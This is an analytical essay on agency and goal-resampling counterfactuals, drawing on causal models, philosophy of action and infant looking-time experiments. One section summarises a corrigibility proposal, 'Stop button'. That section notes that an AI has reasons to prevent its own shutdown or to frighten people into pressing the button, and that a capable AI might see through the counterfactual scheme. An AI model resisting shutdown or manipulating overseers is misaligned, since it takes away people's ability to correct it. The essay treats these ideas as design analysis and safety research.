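# Agency and Counterfactual Goals: Does Seeing Someone as an Agent Mean They Could Have Wanted Something Else?

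## What is being claimed, and what is a goal-resampling counterfactual?

In philosophy, psychology and computer science, an agent is something whose behaviour makes sense given what it wants and believes. For example, Ana leaves her house and turns left because she wants coffee, believes the café is on the left, and finds nothing blocking the pavement. An agent model is a description like this one, which predicts behaviour from a goal, beliefs and the available options. The goal may be a passing aim, such as coffee this morning, or a lasting value, such as a religious commitment, and what is true of one may not be true of the other.

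An agent model also covers cases that never arise. If Ana had wanted a book, she would have turned right, because the bookshop is on the right. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Decision theorists mostly vary a person's circumstances or knowledge and keep the goal fixed. Here Ana's goal changes, while the street, the shops and her beliefs stay the same.

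There is a short argument for treating counterfactuals of this kind as unproblematic. It has two steps:

1. To model someone as an agent is to be able to imagine them pursuing other goals.
2. An intervention on their goal is therefore no less natural than any other intervention in a causal model.

The first step is appealing because an agent model includes a goal, and an observer who understands how that goal affects behaviour can say something about what the agent would do with a different one. If an observer explains Ana's left turn by her wish for coffee but has no idea what she would do if she wanted anything else, the observer seems to have memorised a fact about Ana without understanding her.

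The second step relies on ordinary scientific practice. To estimate what cancer rates would be if nobody smoked, an epidemiologist changes one variable and traces the effects. She does not first have to show that everyone was about to quit. If a goal is another variable that helps to produce behaviour, it is hard to see why changing it should need special justification. But the word "therefore" marks an inference from what an observer can imagine to an operation on the person observed, and whether that inference is valid depends on what "natural" means.

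### Where the idea appears

Max Harms, who works on keeping AI systems open to correction by the people in charge of them, came close to the first step in 2024. On his account, an agent has power over some part of the world when its values lead, through its actions, to that part being as it wants. But a queen may have no opinion on the colour of the palace gates, and the colour is still up to her. Harms answers that an agent can have power over things it is indifferent to, because we can imagine a version of it with different values, and that version would affect them. The remark is brief and depends mostly on the phrase "we can imagine". He later bases a formula for power on the same idea.

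*Stop button*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the second step in a proposal for building an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI with almost any objective has a reason to prevent this, since it achieves nothing while it is off. But rewarding it for being off gives it a reason to frighten people into pressing the button. The post proposes scoring the AI on two imagined versions of the world at once. In one, people want to press the button, and B<sub>s</sub> measures whether the button is pressed and the AI shuts down. In the other, nobody wants to press it, and V<sub>f</sub> measures how well the AI's ordinary objective is met. The AI maximises B<sub>s</sub> + V<sub>f</sub>. Because each version fixes in advance what people want, the AI gains nothing by trying to change what they want.

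To produce the two versions, the post has the AI change only one thing in its simulation of the world. The AI keeps resetting the variable "human wants to press the button" to the chosen value, whatever value the rest of the simulation would have given it. In the comments, the author suggests that in a simple grid world, the AI could model a person as maximising a reward function with some random exploration, and the counterfactual would swap in a different reward function. For the larger problem of getting an AI to respond to people's values, the author suggests choosing a distribution of utility functions, simulating the AI among people whose preferences are drawn from it, and judging the AI by those preferences. This is goal resampling, though the author doesn't call it that. A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, extends the idea beyond a yes-or-no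 button by rewarding the AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, again using counterfactual human behaviour.

*Stop button* expresses doubts about the version with sampled preferences. It doubts that anyone can infer human values from behaviour and questions whether such values exist at all. These doubts apply much more to lasting values than to a passing wish to press a button, and counterfactuals about simple, concrete behaviour seem safer.

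### Learning a goal and setting a goal

A structural causal model makes the operation exact. It is a set of variables, each computed by its own equation from its direct causes and a background factor, which stands for whatever else affects the variable and does not appear in the model. Ana's morning needs four variables:

- The weather is cold with probability 0.5 and otherwise warm.
- Ana wants coffee with probability 0.9 if it is cold and 0.3 if it is warm. Otherwise she wants a book.
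- She wears a coat if it is cold, and only then.
- She turns left for coffee and right for a book.

The second line gives probabilities, but an equation has to give a definite result. So we treat Ana's mood, the background factor for her goal, as a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. On a cold morning she wants coffee if the number is below 0.9, and on a warm morning if it is below 0.3.

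Now suppose a friend mentions that Ana wants coffee today. The probability that the morning is cold and she wants coffee is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that it is warm and she wants coffee is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. She therefore wants coffee with probability 0.6, and the probability that the morning is cold given that she wants coffee is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. Learning her goal raises the probability that she is wearing a coat from 0.5 to 0.75, but only because the goal is evidence about the weather, which determines whether she wears one.

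Suppose instead that something makes Ana want coffee whatever the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator represents this as an intervention, which replaces the equation for her goal with "goal = coffee" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The weather is still cold half the time, so the probability of a coat stays at 0.5. Ana turns left whether we learn that her goal is coffee or set it to coffee, so an observer couldn't distinguish the two cases from her direction alone.

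That 0.5 depends on the direction of the causal arrows. A different Ana might pick her errand first and dress for it. She wants coffee with probability 0.6, and wears a coat with probability 0.75 if she wants coffee and 0.125 if she wants a book. Anyone who recorded only goals and coats would find the same frequencies for both women. But setting the second Ana's goal to coffee does raise the probability of a coat to 0.75, because her coat depends on her goal. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* gives a similar example about a street gang, whose members may join brawls because they are members, or may have become members by brawling. An intervention on the brawl cuts different arrows in the two cases. Likewise, a record of what someone wanted and did will not always settle what changing her goal would do.

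### One particular morning

So far the numbers describe Ana's mornings in general, but a counterfactual is usually about one particular morning. We see Ana in her coat, turning left, and wonder what she would have done if she had wanted a book. Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

First, we infer the background factors from what we saw. The coat shows that it is cold, and the left turn shows that she wants coffee, so her mood is below 0.9. Next, we replace the equation for her goal with "goal = book" and recompute everything that depends on the goal. The weather is still cold and she still wears the coat, but she now turns right. Her mood no longer affects anything, because it entered the model only through the equation we replaced.

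We now have three probabilities that Ana has a coat on when she wants a book. If we only learn that she wants a book, the probability is 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, since the mornings when she wants one are mostly warm. If we set her goal to a book on a morning we know nothing about, it is 0.5. If we set it to a book on the morning when we saw her in the coat, it is 1. Someone might object that if she had wanted a book that morning, it would probably have been warmer, and she would have left the coat at home. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which revises the past to explain how the imagined change came about. It makes sense, but the three-step procedure excludes it by keeping the weather as it was.

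The order of the steps also matters. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* illustrates this with a murder trial in which a journalist testifies that the accused took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to act as if he had not. Suppose a juror sets "took part in the brawl" to false, cuts it off from its causes, and still treats everything she has heard in court as fact. She then has to explain why the journalist and the judge spoke as they did. A conspiracy to frame the accused would explain it, and since a guilty man would not need to be framed, she leans towards acquittal, which is not what the judge intended. Pearl's procedure avoids this problem because it uses the observation in the first step but does not hold it fixed afterwards. The model recomputes what the journalist would have said if there had been no brawl. Similarly, if we changed Ana's goal to a book but insisted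 that she still turned left, we would have to invent a reason for the turn, such as a closed road.

A further question is whether the result matches the everyday meaning of "would". *Causal, Casual and Curious* traces one link between interventions and "would" to a letter from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Stalnaker proposed replacing conditional probabilities with the probabilities of conditionals, so that the probability of *y* under an intervention setting X to *x* becomes the probability that Y would be *y* if X were *x*. Lewis analyzed this using the closest possible worlds in which X is *x*. For Ana, that would be a world as much like this one as possible, except that she wants a book.

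### Drawing the goal afresh

With only two goals in the model, "if Ana had wanted something else" can only mean that she wanted a book. If tea and the cinema are also possible goals, the phrase means setting her goal to a book, tea or the cinema. The equations don't determine the probability of each, so someone has to supply those probabilities. *Causal, Casual and Curious* makes the general point that after an intervention with an "or" in it, the probability of each value may be unrelated to any information we had before the intervention.

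A goal-resampling counterfactual supplies them openly. It is a claim about what would have happened if chance had drawn the person's goal afresh from a stated distribution, called the reference distribution, Q, with the rest of the model kept the same. If Q gives coffee and a book a probability of 0.5 each, then the draw for the morning when Ana turned left in her coat is a coin toss. If it comes up coffee, nothing changes, because setting a variable to the value it already has makes no difference, as *Stop button* points out in its comments. If it comes up book, she turns right. She wears her coat in both cases. So a fresh draw is not quite the same as wanting something else, because half of the time she wants what she wanted before.

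Over all of Ana's mornings the numbers come out as follows.

| | Probability of a coat | Probability of turning left | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| We learn that she wants coffee | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| We set her goal to coffee | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| We draw her goal from Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Resampling breaks the link between the weather and Ana's goal. Before resampling, she turns left on nine cold mornings out of ten, and afterwards on five. Her overall rate of turning left also falls, from 0.6 to 0.5, because Q is not a forecast of what she will want. If Q gave coffee a probability of 0.9, she would turn left on 90% of mornings, though nothing about her would have changed. Her model doesn't determine which Q is right.

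### Four senses of "natural"

With the operation spelled out, the claim that it is "no less natural" than other interventions could mean at least four things.

It could mean that the intervention is well defined. For Ana it clearly is, because the equations and Q determine every probability in the table. But the model must contain a goal to replace. *Stop button* makes this point about its own proposal, which works only if the AI's model of the world is modular enough for someone to identify a variable for wanting to press the button. A model that predicted Ana's movements from the state of every cell in her body might have no such variable. If a model does have one, the do-operator applies to it as it does to any other variable, and in this sense the second step of the argument is close to trivial. We can just as easily set the weather in Ana's model to cold during a heatwave.

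A more demanding meaning is that the goal can change separately from other things. A surgical intervention changes its target and affects everything else only through that target, a requirement that the philosopher James Woodward has turned into precise conditions. Ana's goal meets this requirement because we wrote the model that way. Real people's goals are harder to isolate, and *Stop button* runs into this problem when it sketches how the swap might work in a trained system. It proposes one model for physics and another for people, connected only at the body, so that a different person-model could be substituted. But the new person-model might produce actions outside the normal range of human behaviour. The people in the imagined world are supposed to go for the button in the ways that people actually would, which requires a believable person as well as a changed wish.

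An exchange under *Stop button* concerns whether the change could really come about. A critic distinguishes people who want the AI off "for causes", because they have seen what it is doing, from people who want it off through an "act-of-god-style causal intervention". In the imagined worlds, people's wishes don't depend on the AI's conduct, as they do in the real one. The critic expects a capable AI to notice the mismatch, since everything else it has observed follows ordinary cause and effect, and good behaviour in the imagined worlds then guarantees very little. The author replies that where people already want to press the button the intervention changes nothing, and that the simulations still contain whatever the AI did to provoke them. This is a fair answer for those cases, but it does not help where people have no such wish and no history that would give them one. A passing aim like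 Ana's raises no difficulty, because people change their minds about coffee all the time, but it is much less clear whether a devout woman could have come to want the ruin of her church.

Finally, "natural" could mean that people find the change easy to imagine. This sense is closest to the first step, which is about what an observer can imagine. But ease of imagining is a fact about the observer, and children can easily imagine a teapot that wants to go home. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* offers a related but more robust idea. It calls a class of counterfactual questions natural when a small amount of information yields accurate answers to the whole class. An electrical engineer who keeps a few summary figures for each component can answer many questions about voltages and currents, but those figures don't help with questions about the components' mass or the number of protons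 in a wire. An agent model of Ana does well by this standard. Her goal, her beliefs and the layout of the street are enough to predict where she would go under many different goals. They don't help predict whether she would still have her coat on, which took a model that included the weather.

The argument moves from imagining other goals to intervening on them, and it could succeed in one sense of "natural" but fail in another. If "natural" means only that the intervention has a definite meaning, the conclusion is safe but implies little about Ana. If it means that her goal could change by itself, or could really have been different, the conclusion depends on facts about her that imagining other goals can't establish. Both steps need testing against each sense, starting with whether someone who understands why Ana turned left must be able to think of her wanting a book.

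## Does understanding someone as an agent require being able to think of them with other goals?

A café owner might know Ana well but think about nothing except coffee. He can predict that she will cross the road if workmen have closed the pavement, walk on to the next café if his is shut, and stay at home if she still has coffee in the cupboard. He has never wondered what she would do if she wanted a book. He gets new cases right by using an agent model with only one goal, so he has done more than memorise a fact about Ana, which is all that an observer like this seemed earlier to have done. It therefore isn't obvious that he must also be able to think of her wanting something else, but arguments from Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and Gareth Evans suggest that he must.

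### A rule that takes any desire

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how people predict one another by taking what he calls the intentional stance. We decide to treat someone as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want given her situation and purpose, and predict that she will pursue her goals in the light of her beliefs. He contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed. The design stance lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

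The last part of the procedure is the general rule that agents do what they believe will get them what they want. The rule doesn't mention coffee, so it also applies if Ana wants a book and believes the bookshop is on the right. Anyone who used the rule to explain her left turn therefore has what they need to predict that she would turn right in that case.

Dennett also argues that the rule captures something real about people. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians don't see that indefinitely many other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market. They also miss what Dennett calls "pivot points", where the way people go depends on what they believe or desire and not on their countless other differences. The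 pavement outside Ana's house is a pivot point because people who want coffee go left and people who want a book go right, whatever their height.

However, the stockbroker example varies the means and keeps the goal, since his fingers could have moved differently while he wanted the same shares. Another of Dennett's examples does the same. A human hears Mrs. Gardner's side of a phone call with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's shortcut works because the husband's goal stays the same until he gets home. The café owner's knowledge of Ana is similar, and the intentional stance would keep much of its power if everyone had a single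 goal for life.

Pivot points involve different goals, but those goals may belong to different people. If Ana goes left for coffee while Ben goes right for a book, their desires explain why they go different ways, and we can understand this explanation without thinking of Ana as having Ben's desire.

Dennett holds that, by default, we attribute the desires a creature ought to have, such as survival, food and comfort, and that a bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation. Desires also affect which beliefs we attribute, because Dennett's rule credits people with the truths that are relevant to their interests and available from their experience. If Ana had never cared about books, she might not know where the bookshop is. An observer can change Ana's errand this morning in their model of her without changing much else, but changing a lasting interest may also mean changing what she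 knows.

### Choosing between interpretations

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that we explain an action by pairing something the person favours with a belief that the action will serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. He also alerts a prowler in the bushes, but unintentionally, because he doesn't know the prowler is there.

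Davidson added that the reason for an action is also its cause. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes the central observation that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Ana's sister lives to the left and Ana would quite like to see her. Her wish for coffee and her wish to see her sister each make the left turn reasonable. When we say that she turned left for coffee, we mean that her wish for coffee caused the turn and her wish to see her sister didn't. An observer who could think of only one thing Ana might want couldn't make this distinction.

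Even if Ana turned left because she wanted coffee, she might have turned left without that wish, to see her sister. Knowing that a wish caused an action doesn't tell us what the person would have done without that wish. We would also need a rule that takes account of everything else the person wants.

In his later work on radical interpretation, Davidson asks how someone could come to understand a speaker while knowing neither her language nor her beliefs. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this problem as a circle. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what her words mean, and needs to know what her words mean to work out what she believes. Davidson breaks the circle with a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true.

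Similarly, different combinations of desire and belief can explain the same action. Ana may have turned left because she wants coffee and believes the café is on the left, or because she wants a book and mistakenly believes the bookshop is there. If we charitably assume that she knows her own street, coffee is the better explanation. The interpreter reaches this answer by comparing goals. The inverse-planning models that psychologists use to infer a goal from a path also compare goals.

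The interpreter, though, made a desire for a book fit Ana's left turn by changing Ana's beliefs. The counterfactual "if Ana had wanted a book, she would have turned right" keeps those beliefs and changes the turn instead. The interpreter does need something like this counterfactual, since she rejects the book partly because someone who wanted one and knew the street would turn right. But she uses it only to find out what Ana wants, which doesn't require asking whether Ana could have wanted a book.

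Two rival interpretations of a person can sometimes describe the same state of mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagines Brown and Jones, who bet on what a woman called Ella will do. They attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her, and both win more often than they would by chance. They can still disagree about a decision as serious as suicide. Dennett argues that even if Brown is right about it, Jones can attribute his own mistake to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. There may be no deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. If so, Jones's account is another description of how Ella is, rather than of how she could have been.

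Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Interpretations that differ only in this way are an even less promising source of alternative goals, since 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature.

More generally, we may not be able to draw conclusions about agents from what their interpreters have to do. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces several of Davidson's claims about thought itself back to constraints on a successful interpreter. The corresponding inference here would go from "an interpreter must consider whether Ana wants a book" to "Ana could have wanted a book". But the interpreter has to consider this because she doesn't know what Ana wants, and Ana might have had the same goal every day of her life.

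### Taking thoughts apart

Evans gave a more general argument in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his generality constraint, anyone who can think that a thing has one property, and who has the concept of another, must be able to think that the thing has the other property instead. Thoughts have parts, and a thinker who has the parts can recombine them. So an observer who can think "Ana wants coffee" and has the concept of wanting a book can think "Ana wants a book". Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense, but this one is ordinary.

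Whether the constraint applies to the café owner depends on how he understands "Ana wants coffee". If he understands wanting as something that can have different objects, and he knows what a book is, he can think of her wanting a book even if he never does. But he may understand "wants coffee" as a single unit, like "is sneezing". In that case he lacks the concept of wanting a book, and the constraint does not apply to him. Infants who look ahead to where a hand is going might be in the same position, and only experiments can show whether they are.

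Someone can think that Ana wants a book without knowing where she would go if she did. Predicting that takes something like Dennett's rule. Being able to think that she wants a book also doesn't show that she could have wanted one. Anyone who can think that 7 is odd, and who knows what an even number is, can think that 7 is even, as children sometimes do, but 7 could not have been even.

### "Perhaps she wants it" and "she could have wanted it"

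Suppose a stranger sees a woman carry a can of paraffin into a church and thinks she may want to burn it down. In fact, she is the caretaker and has come to fill the lamps. She is also devout, and perhaps nothing could have made her want the church to burn.

For the stranger, arson is an epistemic alternative, a goal that the woman may have for all he knows. It may not be a counterfactual alternative, a goal that she doesn't have but could have had. Once Ana tells us that she wants coffee, getting a book is no longer an epistemic alternative, but it is still a counterfactual one because she could easily have wanted a book. Learning enough about a person eliminates the epistemic alternatives but not the counterfactual ones.

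Davidson's interpreter needs epistemic alternatives, since her task is to find out which goal the person has. Evans's constraint doesn't guarantee even these, because we can think a thought that we know to be false. Dennett's rule lets us predict that if Ana wants a book, she will turn right. We then know what to expect if we learn that she wants one, but not yet what would have happened if she had wanted one.

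The prediction supports the counterfactual only if the rule that links Ana's goal to her action still holds when something outside the model sets the goal. The equation in the earlier model meets this condition because it makes her direction depend only on her goal. But an observer who has only watched Ana could easily be wrong about what her direction depends on.

Suppose Ana has a daughter, and school is open on 60% of mornings. On those mornings Ana walks her daughter to school, which is on the left, and the early start makes her want coffee. On the other mornings they go to the park, which is on the right, and Ana is rested and wants a book. She always says what she wants, but the observer doesn't know about the daughter. He sees Ana turn left whenever she wants coffee and right whenever she wants a book, and he would have seen the same thing if she had chosen her direction because of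 what she wanted.

Here the school day is a hidden common cause of Ana's wish and the direction she turns. If we set her goal each morning to a book, she still turns left on school days. The table gives the probability of a right turn.

| | Her wish directs the turn | The school day directs the turn |
|---|---|---|
| We learn that she wants a book | 1 | 1 |
| We set her goal to a book | 1 | 0.4 |

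The difference also affects what we should say about a particular morning. If we see Ana turn left and hear that she wants coffee, we would normally say that she would have turned right if she had wanted a book. But if she turned left because of the school run, it must have been a school day, and she would have turned left even if she had wanted a book. The observer's rule predicts her turns perfectly but is wrong about what she would have done with a different goal.

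Someone might object, correctly, that Ana is still an agent here and that the observer has simply picked the wrong goal. She turns left to get her daughter to school, and changing that goal would change her direction. But the observer can't detect his mistake from his record, because the goal, belief and action in it fit together perfectly. He would have to see which way she turns on a school day when she doesn't want coffee.

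Dennett seems to see less of a gap here. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, he claims that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has thereby found a causal power, which experimenters can test by manipulating variables. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign draws a crowd in New York but does less well in Tokyo, and the sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. The example is good because someone could change the sign and count the customers. But that test would give evidence of causation that the predictions alone could not, and a similar test on Ana's wish for coffee on a school day would fail.

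A goal can affect what someone's body does without the person acting on it. Speaks quotes Davidson's example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens, though he never chose to let go. Without the wish, he would have held on, so the movement does depend on his goal. But if he had believed that he could free himself only by gripping harder, the wish might have unnerved him just as much, and his hand would still have loosened. His goal and belief therefore don't combine to produce a suitable action, which an observer who varied only the goal could easily miss.

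If the whole rule still holds, we can say what Ana would have done if she had wanted a book. Whether anything could have made her want one depends on facts about Ana that the rule leaves out.

### Agents with only one goal

If agency required the possibility of having other goals, something that could never have had another goal would not be an agent. Thermostats, digger wasps and a necessarily good God may be examples, but the reasons for doubting that they are agents have little to do with their goals.

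A thermostat that keeps a room at 65 degrees seems to have a fixed goal, if it has one at all. Dennett is willing to credit even this device with a few beliefs and desires, such as a belief that the room is too cold. If the manufacturer adds a dial, anyone can set the goal from outside, and the rule linking the chosen temperature to the boiler works just as well at 60 degrees as at 70. The thermostat then passes the test that Ana failed on the school run, but it is hardly more of an agent than it was without the dial.

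Dennett imagines making a thermostat more like a true believer without giving it a second goal. He adds an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography for it to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. These additions give it more ways to find out about the temperature and control it, but they make its purpose harder to change. An engineer could connect the original control mechanism to a water tank or a train, whereas the improved one fits only the job of heating a room.

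*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that suggests the same answer. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different sensory inputs. Its desire for food unifies this behaviour, and no single chemical explanation covers the same range of cases. A simple thermostat has one switch and one mechanism, so we can explain everything it does without mentioning desire. An animal that cared only about food could meet the condition, but a thermostat would not, even if it had a hundred settings.

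In the nineteenth century, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described how the digger wasp *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a little way off while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Fabre did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in. Philosophers often repeat the story as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is purely mechanical. However, Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in 2013 and pointed out that Fabre had also watched wasps that gave up the extra inspections after two or three rounds.

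The stubborn wasp seems less like an agent because she keeps checking a burrow she has just checked. A wasp with the same goal who learned to skip the inspection would look much more like an agent. Giving the stubborn wasp a second goal wouldn't help if she pursued it just as rigidly. We can say "if she had wanted to feed the cricket to the ants, she would have dragged it to their nest", but it is hard to see what change in the wasp would make this true. We can describe her as having this other goal even if nothing in her nervous system corresponds to it.

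God is the opposite case. On one traditional view, he knows everything, can do anything possible, and is good in every possible world, so he could not have wanted to deceive or torment people for its own sake. Believers still explain what he does by his purposes, and they don't usually think his goodness makes him less of an agent. The philosopher William Rowe argues in *Can God Be Free?* (2004) that a God who could not fail to do the best would not deserve thanks for doing it. That is a serious objection to praising him, but a being can act for a purpose without deserving thanks.

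An observer can still think of God with other goals. In his *Meditations*, Descartes supposed for a while that an all-powerful God might be deceiving him, and later argued that God could not be a deceiver. Until then, divine deception was an epistemic alternative for him, but if his conclusion was right, it was never a counterfactual one. There would be no possible world in which God wants to deceive us, and so no closest one. On Lewis's account, a conditional with an impossible antecedent is true whatever its consequent. "If God had wanted to deceive us, he would have succeeded" and "if God had wanted to deceive us, he would have failed" would then both be true, and neither would be informative.

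We could still write a model with a variable for God's goal and set it to deception, but the model would then describe what a different being with the same power and knowledge would do if it wanted to deceive people. Anyone who objects that a necessarily good agent makes no sense needs an argument that doesn't assume every agent could have had other goals, since that is the claim in question.

### Could the agent have done something else?

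People who think that agency requires alternatives often mean alternative *actions* rather than alternative goals. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), the philosopher Helen Steward argues that to act is to settle something that was open until then. When Ana turns left, she must have been able to refrain from turning, given everything that had happened up to that moment, including what she wished for. Steward therefore requires that Ana could have acted differently with the same goal, whereas the argument about goals is about what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

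Ana's original model shows how different these can be. It specifies which way she would turn for each goal, but her goal and the layout of the street together determine the turn. If the model were the whole truth about Ana, she would never meet Steward's requirement. A God with only one possible goal might meet it, if he could choose between two equally good worlds.

In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), Christian List also argues that people can have alternative actions open to them, even if physics is deterministic. A description such as "Ana is at her door and wants coffee" fits many exact physical states. Some of them could lead to a left turn and others to a right turn, even if the laws of physics determine what follows from each. On List's view, more than one action can therefore be open to her at the level at which we describe people as agents. If he is right, Ana could have turned right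 while wanting coffee, but it doesn't follow that she could have wanted a book.

### What survives of the first step

The claim that anyone who models a person as an agent can imagine them pursuing other goals is too strong, but a narrower claim is defensible. Suppose an observer explains Ana's left turn by a general rule about goals, beliefs and options, and has concepts of other things a person might want. This observer must be able to work out where someone in Ana's position would go with a different goal. If the observer also means that Ana's wish for coffee caused her to turn left in accordance with the rule, the observer is committed to thinking that Ana herself would follow the rule if something gave her another goal, at least when that goal is ordinary enough not to disrupt her beliefs or unnerve her.

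The observer can accept all of this and still deny that anything could have given Ana that goal. The café owner doesn't have to accept even that, because his rule is only about coffee. He may never be able to say where she would go for a book, but he can still treat her as an agent and have her coffee ready when she comes in.

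## What do experiments show about how people attribute goals?

Infants may resemble the invented café owner. A baby who can tell what a hand is reaching for might not realize that it could be reaching for something else. Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long babies look at events. They show an infant the same event until the infant gets bored, then change something. If the infant looks longer at one change than at another, the infant probably expected it less.

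### A hand and two toys

In 1998, Amanda Woodward studied what infants notice about a reach by measuring how long they looked at it. A hand repeatedly took one of two toys, such as a ball beside a bear. The toys then swapped places. On some trials the hand went to the new place for the same ball, and on others it went to the old place and took the bear. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the bear, so they seemed to have remembered it as reaching for the ball rather than to the left. They didn't show this pattern when an arm-sized rod touched the toys.

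Many laboratories have repeated the result. Woo et al. (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, describe it in infants at 6 and 9 months. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, look equally long at both reaches in the standard version. But Woo et al. argue that infants can work out the goal of a reach before they have any experience reaching.

However, when a hand always takes a ball and leaves a bear, infants might encode the ball as wanted, the bear as unwanted, or both. If they encode both, then even a baby who sees a goal has some thought of what the agent passed up. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), in *Infants' representations of others' goals*, separated these possibilities by keeping one object on stage throughout and replacing the other on every trial. For 16 seven-month-olds, the hand always took the permanent object. For another 16, it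 always took the new object and left the permanent one. In the first group, 14 of the 16 infants looked longer when the hand switched its choice than when it chose as before, but only 4 of the 16 in the second group did.

Fourteen-month-olds didn't react either when the hand picked up the object it had always left. They already understood a good deal about goals, so immaturity doesn't obviously explain the result. The younger infants hadn't simply ignored that object, since seven-month-olds noticed when an object that had always stood still began to move without a hand. Infants in these experiments kept track of what the hand reached for, but apparently not of what it avoided.

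### Nothing else to choose

Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, replaced the hand with a box that seemed to move by itself. Five-month-olds looked longer when the box switched to the other object, much as older infants do with a hand. But in another condition, the infants watched the box approach the only object present, and a second object appeared just before the test. These infants looked about equally long whichever object the box then approached.

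The one-object condition matters for the claim that seeing an agent means being able to imagine other goals. The box approached the same object repeatedly, as in the two-object version, except that there was nothing else to approach. If infants can see a goal only when the agent has passed over another object, perhaps even a five-month-old thinks of a goal as one of several things an agent might pursue.

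The one-object result has held up well. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, list similar findings for infants from 3.5 to 12.5 months old, with people as well as boxes as the agents. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* used a one-object condition as a control. Without the competing object in the opening films, infants no longer looked longer at a hand that switched to a new object.

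The meaning of this result is less clear. One explanation is that the infants do attribute a goal to the box but realise that it has never had a chance to choose the second object, so they can't tell which it will prefer. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* describes this reasoning, in which repeatedly approaching an object reveals a preference only if a second object was available. On this view, infants are quite sophisticated, since they allow that the box might have preferred something else.

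Hernik and Southgate find this implausible. If we see one person chasing another into a crowd, we expect the chase to continue even if we don't know what the pursuer thinks of everyone else there. They suggest instead that the infants never attributed a goal, because a straight approach to a single object gives too little evidence of one.

In one experiment, nine-month-olds watched an animated red block enter from the top of the screen, go around a wall and stop beside the only other object. The wall's width varied between trials, and the detour varied with it. After four trials, that object moved to the other side of the screen and a new object took its place. A second group saw the block follow the same curved path with no wall in the way. A third group saw a wall that was too short to make the detour necessary.

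| What infants saw before the new object appeared | Infants who looked longer when the block went to the new object |
|---|---|
| A detour that the wall made necessary | 12 of 16 |
| The same detour with no wall | 7 of 16 |
| The same detour around a wall too short to require it | 8 of 16 |

The infants in the first group expected the block to stay with the same object, although they had never seen it reject another. They might have thought it was rejecting the wall, but then the short wall should have had the same effect. With 16 infants in each group, two or three babies could have changed the result. But Feiman and colleagues cite a study by Biro, Verschoor and Coenen (2011) that found the same pattern, and the seven-month-olds in their own study also expected the hand to stay with the same object when the alternative was new to them. Seeing an agent reject an alternative therefore seems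 to be one clue that it has a goal, and infants who have another clue can do without it.

The other clue is efficiency, which György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues had studied since 1995. They showed 12-month-olds an animated ball that jumped over a barrier to reach another ball. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the ball made its familiar jump than if it took a new, direct route, suggesting that they expected the direct route. Infants who had seen the ball jump with no barrier in its way from the start formed no such expectation.

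Csibra and colleagues later extended this work to one object chasing another. Infants looked longer when the pursuer ran past its target than when it caught up, but running past might just be more fun to watch. To check for this, Wagner repeated the experiment with 12-month-olds in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* and added a version that didn't begin with a chase. The infants still expected the chase to end with the pursuer catching its target.

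In all these efficiency experiments, the goal stays the same and the surroundings change. The infant expects the ball to go straight once the barrier is gone, just as the café owner predicts that Ana will cross the road to avoid the workmen. Neither has to consider what would happen if the agent wanted something else.

### People who want different things

By 13 months, infants seem to treat a goal as belonging to a particular person. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes an experiment in which infants watched someone repeatedly play with one object. The infants looked longer, as if surprised, when that person then reached for a different object, but not when a new person did. This shows that infants don't expect the new person to share the first person's goal, but it doesn't show that they can imagine the first person having the new person's goal.

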